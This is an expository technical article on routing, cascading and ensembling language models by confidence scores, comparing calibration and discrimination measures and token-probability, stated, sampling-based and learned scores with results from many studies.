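# Routing and combining language models by their confidence

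## Combining several models, and what a confidence score has to do

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 182,000 such models in the public library of the company Hugging Face. They differ in size and price, and they get different questions wrong. A system with access to several models has to choose, for each query, which ones to run and whose answer to return. Many systems choose by confidence score, a number that should be higher when an answer is more likely to be correct. The score may come from the model's own statement of how sure it is, from the probabilities it gave its tokens, or from how often its answers agree when it is given the same query several times.

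Suppose a user asks three models what year a treaty came into force. Model A answers 1912 with a confidence score of 0.92, model B answers 1913 with 0.81, and model C answers 1921 with 0.64. No two agree, so a majority vote can't pick an answer. The simplest rule, maximum-confidence selection, returns the answer with the highest score, here 1912. This is sensible only if A is right more often when it reports 0.92 than B is when it reports 0.81, and that may not be true.

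### Router, cascade, ensemble

Sending the question to all three models was an expensive choice. A router avoids that expense by using only the question to pick one model, before any model has answered. A cascade runs its models in sequence, usually from cheap to expensive. After each answer it either stops or escalates, which means passing the query to the next model (papers often call this deferral). An ensemble lets every model answer, then combines the answers or selects one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) also classifies methods by when they choose among models or answers. Terminology varies, and Chen and colleagues use "LLM Ensemble" for all three methods and call a router an "ensemble before inference".

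The costs follow from the timing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, paired a small model, Ministral-3-8B, with a larger one, Gemma-4-26B, and used the parameter count in billions as a crude stand-in for price. A router then pays 8 or 26 per query, and an ensemble pays 34 every time. A cascade pays 8 for every query and a further 26 for the fraction ρ that it escalates, so its average cost is 8 + 26ρ. It undercuts the large model only while ρ stays below 18/26, or about 69%. These are some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many academic subjects:

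| Arrangement | Models run per query | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | one | 8.00 | 75.94% |
| Large model alone | one | 26.00 | 79.08% |
| Router (RouteLLM) | one | 15.98 | 78.38% |
| Cascade (Margin Sampling) | one or two | 20.34 | 79.80% |
| Ensemble (Asymmetric Duo) | two | 34.00 | 80.65% |

The cascade escalated a little under half of the queries and still scored 0.7 points higher than the large model. The small model is right on some questions that the large one misses, so keeping the small model's answer sometimes improves accuracy as well as saving money.

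A router also has less to go on. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, found that success in both schemes hangs mostly on the estimate of quality. A router needs a forecast of how well each model will do on a question it has not yet answered, while a cascade can inspect an answer that exists. The scores in the treaty example belong to answers, so they serve cascades and ensembles directly, and a router has to make do with a prediction. (The same authors also define a hybrid, cascade routing, which may start with any model and then move on to any other.)

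### The best single model and the oracle

Any combination has to beat the best single model, meaning the model with the highest average accuracy on the task, used alone. In the table above that is Gemma-4-26B. At the other end stands the oracle, an unattainable selector that returns a correct answer whenever at least one model has one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write its accuracy over N queries as

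$$A_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{m} Y_{i,m},$$

where $Y_{i,m}$ is 1 if model m answers query i correctly and 0 otherwise. One minus this figure is the co-failure rate, the share of queries that every model gets wrong. If the treaty came into force in 1913, the oracle scores a point for model B's answer, whatever the confidence scores were.

The gap between the best single model and the oracle is the most that selection could gain. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which covers 14 models on 294 test items, the best single model got 245 right and the oracle 274, a gap of 9.9 percentage points. The paper's pilot used a threshold set in advance, under which a gap below 5 points would not justify building a router. The oracle stayed 7 to 11 points ahead under seven ways of scoring the answers, although the best single model varied. Most of such a gap usually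 remains after routing. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects averages from LLMRouterBench, a benchmark of 33 models and 21 datasets, on which the best single model reaches 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the oracle 91.6%. The best router therefore closes about a sixth of the gap.

The oracle also slightly overstates what the pool can do, because it benefits from lucky samples. A model that solves a problem half the time may get it right or wrong on any given run. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) measures this effect for strong models. Always calling the best model scored 96.13%, and choosing the model with the highest success rate on each problem, estimated from 30 samples, scored 97.40%. An oracle computed from a single sample per model scored between 97.4% and 98.6%, so the variation from sampling was about as large as the gain from choosing a model for each problem.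 Luck matters less in weaker pools. When Lu and colleagues replaced single samples with the majority verdict of ten, their oracle fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

Adding models raises oracle accuracy but doesn't necessarily raise the accuracy actually achieved. In the pool-size experiments of *OrchSLM* (2026), which combine small language models, oracle accuracy kept rising with each added model, while achieved accuracy typically peaked at three or four models. A new model adds some correct answers that no other model gave, but it also adds wrong answers that it repeats consistently, which make it harder for the confidence score to pick out the correct ones.

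### Calibration and discrimination

For a model m, the calibration curve gives the actual share of correct answers at each score:

$$g_m(s) = \Pr(\text{the answer is correct} \mid \text{model } m \text{ gave it score } s).$$

Suppose that in past records, A's answers scored at 0.92 were right 70% of the time and B's answers scored at 0.81 were right 85% of the time. Then $g_A(0.92) = 0.70$ and $g_B(0.81) = 0.85$, and the system should have returned B's answer, 1913. A model $m$ is calibrated if $g_m(s) = s$ at every score $s$ it uses, so that, for example, its answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its score doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

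That model lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to rank a model's correct answers above its wrong ones. A model can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse, as two toy models show, each right on 90% of questions. The flat model gives every answer a score of 0.90, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for sorting. The sharp model gives each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98. It is badly calibrated, since its answers at 0.98 are never right, but a threshold of 0.985 keeps all its correct answers and rejects all its errors.

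Three standard measures register this differently. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ by score and averages the gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|.$$

The flat model has an ECE of 0. With ten equal-width bins, both of the sharp model's scores fall in the top bin, where the accuracy is 0.90 and the mean score is 0.989, so its ECE is 0.089. Bins fine enough to separate 0.98 from 0.99 would raise its ECE to 0.107, so the result depends on the binning.

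AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the flat model, no better than a coin toss, and 1 for the sharp one.

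The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared distance between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The flat model gets 0.090 and the sharp model 0.096, so by this measure a score with no information narrowly beats one that separates right from wrong perfectly. A decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows why: the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between score and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is how far the accuracy at each score departs from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.090 for the flat model and 0.096 − 0.090 + 0.090 for the sharp model. The sharp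 model's resolution is as high as it can be, and it loses only because of its reliability term. Replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.98 with 0 removes that term and brings its Brier score to zero. No relabelling can separate the flat model's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

Real scores behave in much the same way. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several scores on 10,705 answers from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, which got 81% of them right. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal state had an AUROC of 0.88 but a poor ECE of 0.22. The model's stated confidence had a much better ECE, 0.07, but an AUROC of 0.57, barely above chance. Alves and Vermeersch then fitted a monotonic rescaling, which changes the scores but keeps their order. The classifier's ECE fell to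 0.006 and its Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09, while the Brier score of stated confidence stayed at 0.15. When the selected answers had to be at least 95% accurate, the classifier could select 62% of all answers and stated confidence could select none. Nearly all the questions were reading comprehension and there was only one model, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over. However, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on factual and mathematical questions with a different family of models. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), mostly because it stayed close to the average accuracy, but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

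Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because AUROC does not measure whether scores match the actual probability of being correct. Alves and Vermeersch worry more about scores that do not separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which rescaling cannot fix. Which of them is right about a given system depends on what the system compares each score with.

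### Comparing scores within a model and across models

When each model in a cascade has its own threshold, only the ranking of that model's scores affects which queries escalate. Applying the same strictly increasing function to a model's scores and its threshold leaves the same queries escalating, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, built cascades this way for grading students' mathematical explanations, and noted that choosing the thresholds "requires no assumptions about absolute calibration levels". The thresholds were 0.77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.80 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.99 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Burleigh adds that calibration is still useful in practice, because a threshold on a badly calibrated score will probably need fresh labelled data in each new setting.

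Selection across models is a different matter, because it sets A's number against B's. Stretching A's scores alone can now change whose answer comes back. The two toy models show how much this can cost. Assume that their errors are independent, and give both of them every question. Maximum-confidence selection always returns the sharp model's answer, since even its wrong answers carry 0.98 and the flat model never goes above 0.90. The result is 90% accuracy, no better than either model alone. A cascade that starts with the sharp model and escalates below 0.985 sends exactly the sharp model's errors to the flat model, which corrects nine in ten of them. That gives 99%, as much as the oracle, from the same raw scores. Maximum-confidence selection reaches 99% too, once each model's scores have gone through its own calibration curve. (If the flat model missed the very questions that the sharp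 one misses, every one of these figures would be 90%.)

Some systems that look like simple cascades need confidence scores that are comparable across models. A cascade with one threshold for all its models treats 0.9 from one as equal to 0.9 from another, so Zhang and colleagues calibrate each model before applying a shared cutoff. Most routers also need comparable scores. Lu and colleagues describe the typical router as a predictor that estimates each model's chance of success on the query, followed by a selector that picks the model with the highest estimate. If the estimates are too high for one model, that model gets too many queries.

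Two models can have different calibration curves, so that the same score corresponds to different accuracies. This calibration mismatch makes it risky to compare their raw scores. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026), a paper on combining models that fill in text in no fixed order, warns that direct comparison can favour an overconfident model regardless of how reliable it is. Burleigh's three small models could have this problem. Gemini's stated confidence averaged about 0.99 and its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with about 0.90 and 91.7% for Claude and about 0.82 and 88.2% for GPT. A system that chose the judgement with the highest score each time would nearly always return Gemini's, although Claude was right more often.

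## How a confidence score is obtained from a language model

Burleigh's three models wrote out their confidence scores. A score can also come from token probabilities, from agreement among repeated samples, or from a small predictor trained on the model's past successes and errors. These four kinds of score need different access to the model. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ranks reading a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally for each token) as needing the most access, followed by token probabilities and then repeated sampling, which needs only the text. A pool that mixes open and commercial models can compare only the kinds of score available from all of them.

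### Token-probability scores

Before a language model emits a token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ after a prompt $x$, the score based on the mean log-probability is

$$c_{\text{tok}} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

One confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer doesn't score lower just for being long. If a model writes 1913 as "19" with probability 0.9 and then "13" with probability 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

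For multiple-choice questions, a system can instead measure confidence by the margin, which is the probability of the top option minus that of the runner-up. A model that gives its top option 0.48 and the runner-up 0.46 has a margin of 0.02. With the same top probability but a runner-up at 0.18, the margin is 0.30.

P(True) takes two steps. The model first answers, and then a new prompt shows it the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "True" as the next token, normalised against "False":

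$$c_{\text{true}} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

The mean log-probability and the margin require no extra model calls, and P(True) requires one short call. All three need a provider that returns token probabilities. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not return them, so *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses only scores computed from text for those two models.

A token-probability score measures how likely a string is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. A model may split its probability between "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein", so each string scores lower than the answer should. Training models to follow instructions causes a larger error in the other direction, making scores too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training,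 using the probabilities they gave to the answer options in MMLU. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error. With both changes, the error of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

### Stated confidence

Any model that returns text can state its confidence. The prompt asks for an answer and a probability or percentage, and the system extracts the number and rescales it to between 0 and 1. This adds a few tokens to the output. With several samples, a system can take the set $S$ of those that gave the majority answer $\hat{a}$ and average the numbers $c_i$ they stated:

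$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} c_i.$$

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging a model's confidence over several samples worked better than asking once in most settings. The exceptions included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions. When a model is already very accurate, a few stray samples can make the average too low. Having the model express its confidence in words and converting those words to numbers worked relatively badly.

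What a stated probability measures also depends on when the model writes it. *CALIBER* (2026) separates a probability stated before the reasoning, which can depend only on the question, from one stated after the answer, which can also depend on that answer. The early probability estimates whether the model will solve the problem, so it is closer to what a router needs to choose a model before any has answered. A cascade needs the later probability because it decides whether to keep an answer that a model has already given.

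Models tend to state a few round values, which makes the score coarse. Where token probabilities are available, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a way round this. The confidence is a digit $d$ from 0 to 9, each digit stands for a band one tenth wide, and the score averages over the probabilities of all ten digits:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\Bigl(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\Bigr).$$

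If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.88. Using only the most likely digit would give 0.95.

Stated confidence fails mainly by staying high when the answers get worse. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B got 73% right and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.18. On SimpleQA, it got 7% right and the error was 0.66. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, explain this pattern arithmetically. If a model gives every answer the same score $q$ and its accuracy $a$ is below $q$, its expected calibration error is $q - a$, which grows as accuracy falls. Some answers also lack a usable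 score. On another of Xi and Zhang's four question sets, Qwen3-14B stated one for only 72% of its answers.

Kumaran, cited by Xi and colleagues, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, the number reflects how likely the model is to submit an answer, and rescaling it cannot add the missing information about correctness. The severity of the problem depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.37 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

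### Sampling agreement

To measure agreement, a system runs the same query $K$ times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, extracts the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, and computes the share that match the majority answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

This method needs no special access, but it takes $K$ full runs, and with reasoning models every run includes a long chain of thought. The score is also coarse when $K$ is small. With five samples, a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split both give a score of 0.6. The entropy of the answers, $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the share of samples giving answer $a$, distinguishes these two cases. It is 0.67 for the first split and 0.95 for the second, and higher entropy means less certainty.

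*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested entropy with five samples per prompt on 130 prompts. Its AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made so few errors that the interval around its AUROC is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77. AUROC varied more by task than by model. It was 0.96 for flagging broken formatting instructions, but 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on school mathematics.

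As $K$ grows, $C$ approaches the probability that the model produces its most likely answer. Taking more samples makes the estimate of that probability more precise, but it doesn't show whether the answer is correct, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has $C = 1$.

### An audit of sampling agreement

Ding (2026) studies how often this happens in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In the study, 53 members of a graduate computer science cohort drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 samples in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano against mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini against the full GPT-4.1.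 Several participants often covered the same question, so Ding could see which errors recurred under different people's prompts.

Agreement did predict whether the majority answer was right, but weakly. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA the full model fared worst by most measures:

| Model on GPQA | Majority answer right | Mean agreement | Entries with agreement of 80% or more | Wrong among those |
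|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.76 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.82 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 0.79 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.89 | 77% | 48% |

(The mini row comes from the runners who compared it with the full model.) GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the entries, and on 48% of those its majority answer was wrong. Its answers agreed with each other more than mini's did but were no more accurate. A system that accepted high-agreement answers would have accepted nearly as many wrong ones as right ones. Ding suggested that training after the initial phase concentrates a model's probability on one answer faster than it makes that answer correct, but did not identify the cause.

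On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% agreement, with at most 30% of samples correct) for every runner who tried them. A few of these questions may have faulty answer keys. On others, the model may favor certain positions in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The intervals overlap, but mini kept the same majority answer across the orders on only 35% of the questions, so some of its samples agreed on a letter rather than on the content of an answer.

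Because the runners had not recorded which model versions they used, Ding repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 questions with fixed versions. Mean agreement was again 0.82 for mini and 0.89 for GPT-4.1, and each model got 48% of the questions right.

These models are from 2025, and Ding also ran a smaller check on the later Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. At least eight of Opus's ten samples agreed on 88% of the questions, and Opus was wrong on 36% of those. The corresponding error rates were 20% for Sonnet and 43% for Haiku, so high agreement was still a poor guarantee of a correct answer. Opus got 58% right overall and Sonnet 63%, a gap of about two questions, which is too small to show that Opus is the weaker model. The results can't be compared directly with the GPT-4.1 figures because Ding could not set the randomness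 of the sampling and the Claude models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer.

Ding compared three confidence scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the intervals were too wide to separate them. Ding obtained a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and only 3 of 50 AIME questions.

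Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling than for deciding when to escalate. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus took about 20 samples per question instead of 50, at the same error rate. A simulated cascade that passed low-agreement questions to the larger models peaked at 36% accuracy, while always using mini gave 40%.

### Learned scores

A learned score comes from training on answers whose correctness is already known. The cheapest version is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state $h$ at one token. Xi and colleagues ran their reasoning models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state just before the final answer:

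$$c_{\text{probe}} = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights. After that, scoring an answer costs almost nothing, but only someone who can see the model's internals can do it. On all four sets of questions and for both models, the probe beat stated confidence on expected calibration error, AUROC and Brier score, and its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower. Three of the four sets were new to the probe. On mathematics problems, however, its ranking carried over and its probability scale did not, so a probe needs recalibrating when the type of task changes.

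The probe was much worse at picking the best of several answers to one question. Its AUROC within a single question was only about 0.65 for Qwen3-14B, and returning the sample with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote. Most of its discrimination came from separating questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. This may matter less for choosing between models, where the system has to identify which model is stronger on the question. Xi and colleagues did not test that use. Instead, they calibrated the model by using the probe's scores as training targets, so that the model itself would state better confidence scores.

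Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, build the score into the model. Their method, Self-REF, has three steps. The model answers a set of training questions, and the system appends a special "confident" token to each correct answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one. The model then trains on these examples, with the wrong answers themselves masked so that it doesn't learn to repeat them. At run time the score is the probability of the confident token after the model's answer:

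$$c_{\text{ref}} = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}.$$

Chuang and colleagues used it to decide when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 should pass a question to the 70-billion-parameter version. They call this routing, but it is a cascade because the small model answers first. On MMLU, the pair matched the large model's accuracy by escalating 39% of questions. The pair had to escalate 90% when confidence came from the token probabilities of a small model fine-tuned without the special tokens, and all questions when it came from stated confidence.

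Better calibration did not guarantee better routing. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the fine-tuned token probabilities were better calibrated than Self-REF on all three of the paper's measures, including expected calibration error (0.059 against 0.066) and Brier score (0.265 against 0.278). Routing by them still required escalating 80% of questions, against 40% for Self-REF. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, token probabilities from the untuned model had half the calibration error of the fine-tuned ones, but routing by them required escalating 90% of questions, against 70%. This fits the earlier point that a cascade with its own threshold uses only the order of a model's scores. Discrimination may not explain the whole gap, because fine-tuning also changes the small model's answers, and a more accurate small model needs to escalate fewer questions.

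Self-REF needs a model whose weights the user can train, and labelled examples similar to the questions the model will be used on. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, and tested it on MMLU, the share of questions it had to escalate rose from about 40% to 70%. They call the loss slight, but it halves the share that Llama answers without escalating, from about 60% to 30%.

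### The same answer with a different score

The way a system measures confidence can change the score greatly, even when the answer is fixed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets and computed each answer's token-probability score after different prompts. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.70, therefore did better than token probabilities computed after the bare question but worse than those computed after the original prompt.

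Most of the shift came from the instruction. Moving the "Answer:" label elsewhere in the conversation made little difference, but adding a request for a short guess changed which score ranked answers better on average. A threshold or calibration curve is therefore valid only for the prompt that produced it. When a model scores its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score under the prompt that generated the answer.

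*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence scores on 11 models and found that most stayed steady when the prompt was paraphrased without altering what it asked for, such as from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". The more worrying result is that some scores also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. The paper measured how much more a method's scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, where 0 means they differ equally in both cases. On SciQ, a set of science questions, stated confidence got 0.03 and P(True) got 0.18. A probe that reads only the end of the question necessarily got 0.00, because it never sees the answer.

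Standard measures can completely miss that a confidence score ignores the answer it is meant to judge. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a random difficulty and used a score equal to the chance of getting a question of that difficulty right, whatever the answer given. The score was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83.

Kim and Kang found a similar weakness when they asked models to rate supplied answers. The models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more stated confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. The form of an answer had a larger effect than correctness, as the dataset's standard form of a correct answer scored 0.114 higher than an equally correct alternative.

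A model's confidence score also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models each option of an MMLU question in turn, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the same option was higher when it appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence across the four options should add up to 100%, but it came to between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own and between 135% and 243% for those presented as the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points.

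Putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for the score reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The bias also varies between models. When the score was a stated percentage, the bias was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 35 points for Qwen3 with 30 billion. In a system where each model rates its own answer, a bias like that would give Qwen3 an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

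### Comparisons on reasoning models

Reasoning models might be expected to change the balance between these scores, since one long chain of thought can already explore several candidate answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and the plain average of the two on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. These are the AUROC figures:

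| Subject | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining both scores over two samples worked better than using either score alone over eight. The weighting hardly mattered, as long as neither score was ignored. Del and colleagues also tried six ways of asking a model to state its confidence, and the AUROC in mathematics ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 depending on the wording. Asking for just a number did about as well as giving more elaborate instructions.

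Which method works best may depend on why a model is uncertain. *Why Don't You Know?* compared stated confidence on GPT-5.4 with several scores that measure how far sampled answers differ in meaning, using the prediction rejection ratio, a measure of discrimination where higher is better. When gaps in the model's knowledge were the only source of uncertainty, the best sampling score reached 0.745 and stated confidence 0.625. When further sources of uncertainty were added, the same sampling score fell to 0.385, while stated confidence fell only to 0.542. This is probably because samples also differ when a question has several acceptable answers, and a sampling score treats those differences as low confidence.

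## Cascades that escalate when the current model is unsure

In a cascade, a confidence score with a high AUROC directs escalations towards the first model's mistakes, but this helps only if the next model can correct them. The score's usefulness therefore depends partly on the next model, which has not yet run when the cascade decides whether to escalate.

### The algorithm and its costs

Image-recognition systems used cascades long before anyone applied them to language models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, popularised the method for commercial language models, whose prices then differed by two orders of magnitude. An input token cost 150 times as much with GPT-4 as with the small model GPT-J. Their system handles a query in four steps:

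1. The first model on a fixed list answers the query.
2. A scoring model reads the query and the answer and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold for that model, the system returns the answer and stops.
4. Otherwise the next model answers, and steps 2 and 3 repeat. The last model has no threshold, so the system returns its answer whatever the score.

The scoring model is DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any on the list, trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Its only input is text, so it also works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

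A query pays for every model it reaches. If $c_i$ is the average cost of model $i$ on the queries that get to it, a cascade of $K$ models costs on average

$$c_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{K} c_i\,\Pr(\text{the query reaches model } i).$$

A query that reaches the last model costs more than if it had been sent there directly, so the savings must come from queries that stop early. Given a budget per query, FrugalGPT searches for the list of models and the thresholds that give the highest accuracy on labelled training queries. Trying every combination would take too long, so the search skips lists whose models rarely disagree and estimates accuracy at most settings by interpolating between a few measured ones.

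Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested a cascade on financial headlines, where the task is to say which way the gold price is moving, with a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost. The search chose GPT-J first, then J1-Large, then GPT-4. The cascade kept GPT-J's answer only if it scored above 0.96, but kept J1-Large's if it scored above 0.37. The thresholds probably differ because of price, since escalating from GPT-J led to the fairly cheap J1-Large, while escalating from J1-Large led to the expensive GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could be more accurate because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of all headlines.

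When the goal was only to match the best single model, the savings were 98% on the headlines, 73% on a legal task and 59% on conversational questions. These results are based on 2023 models and prices, and the gap between GPT-J and GPT-4 was unusually wide. The method also needs labelled examples that resemble the queries it will receive. It can also waste money. On one query, the cascade called all three models because the scores were low, even though the models all gave the same answer.

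Many later cascades drop the separate scoring model and use the answering model's own confidence. In Burleigh's grading cascades, which use stated confidence, the Claude pair cost 76% less than sending everything to the larger model and cut the median delay by 61%. The Gemini pair's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.026 lower than that of its larger model alone (interval 0.010 to 0.042). Gemini's small model was nearly always very confident, so its score gave the cascade little basis for deciding which answers to escalate.

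Sampling agreement adds a cost that is easy to overlook. The small model has to produce all $k$ samples for every query, including the queries that never escalate. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, count the cost of one small-model answer as 1 and one large-model answer as $\gamma$. If the cascade escalates a share $r$ of the queries, it costs $k + r\gamma$, while always calling the large model costs $\gamma$. The cascade is cheaper only if

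$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}.$$

A cascade that draws ten samples from the small model and escalates 30% of queries saves money only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues used versions of Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, a cost ratio of about 12. At its most accurate setting, their ten-sample cascade escalated 56% of queries and cost 16.7 units per query, where one unit is the cost of one small-model answer. This was 39% more than calling the large model every time. With five samples, the cascade cost between 9.8 and 11.6 units, less than always calling the large model, while at least matching its accuracy. The AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was about the same with five samples (0.865) as with ten (0.862), but fell to 0.791 with three.

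### When an escalation is worth its cost

Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability that the small model's answer to query $x$ is right, and $p_2(x)$ the same for the large model. Let $c$ be the cost of one call to the large model, measured in correct answers. A value of 0.1 means that the operator would pay for ten extra calls to gain one more correct answer. Keeping the small model's answer is worth $p_1(x)$, and escalating is worth $p_2(x) - c$. The best rule is therefore to escalate when

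$$p_2(x) - p_1(x) > c.$$

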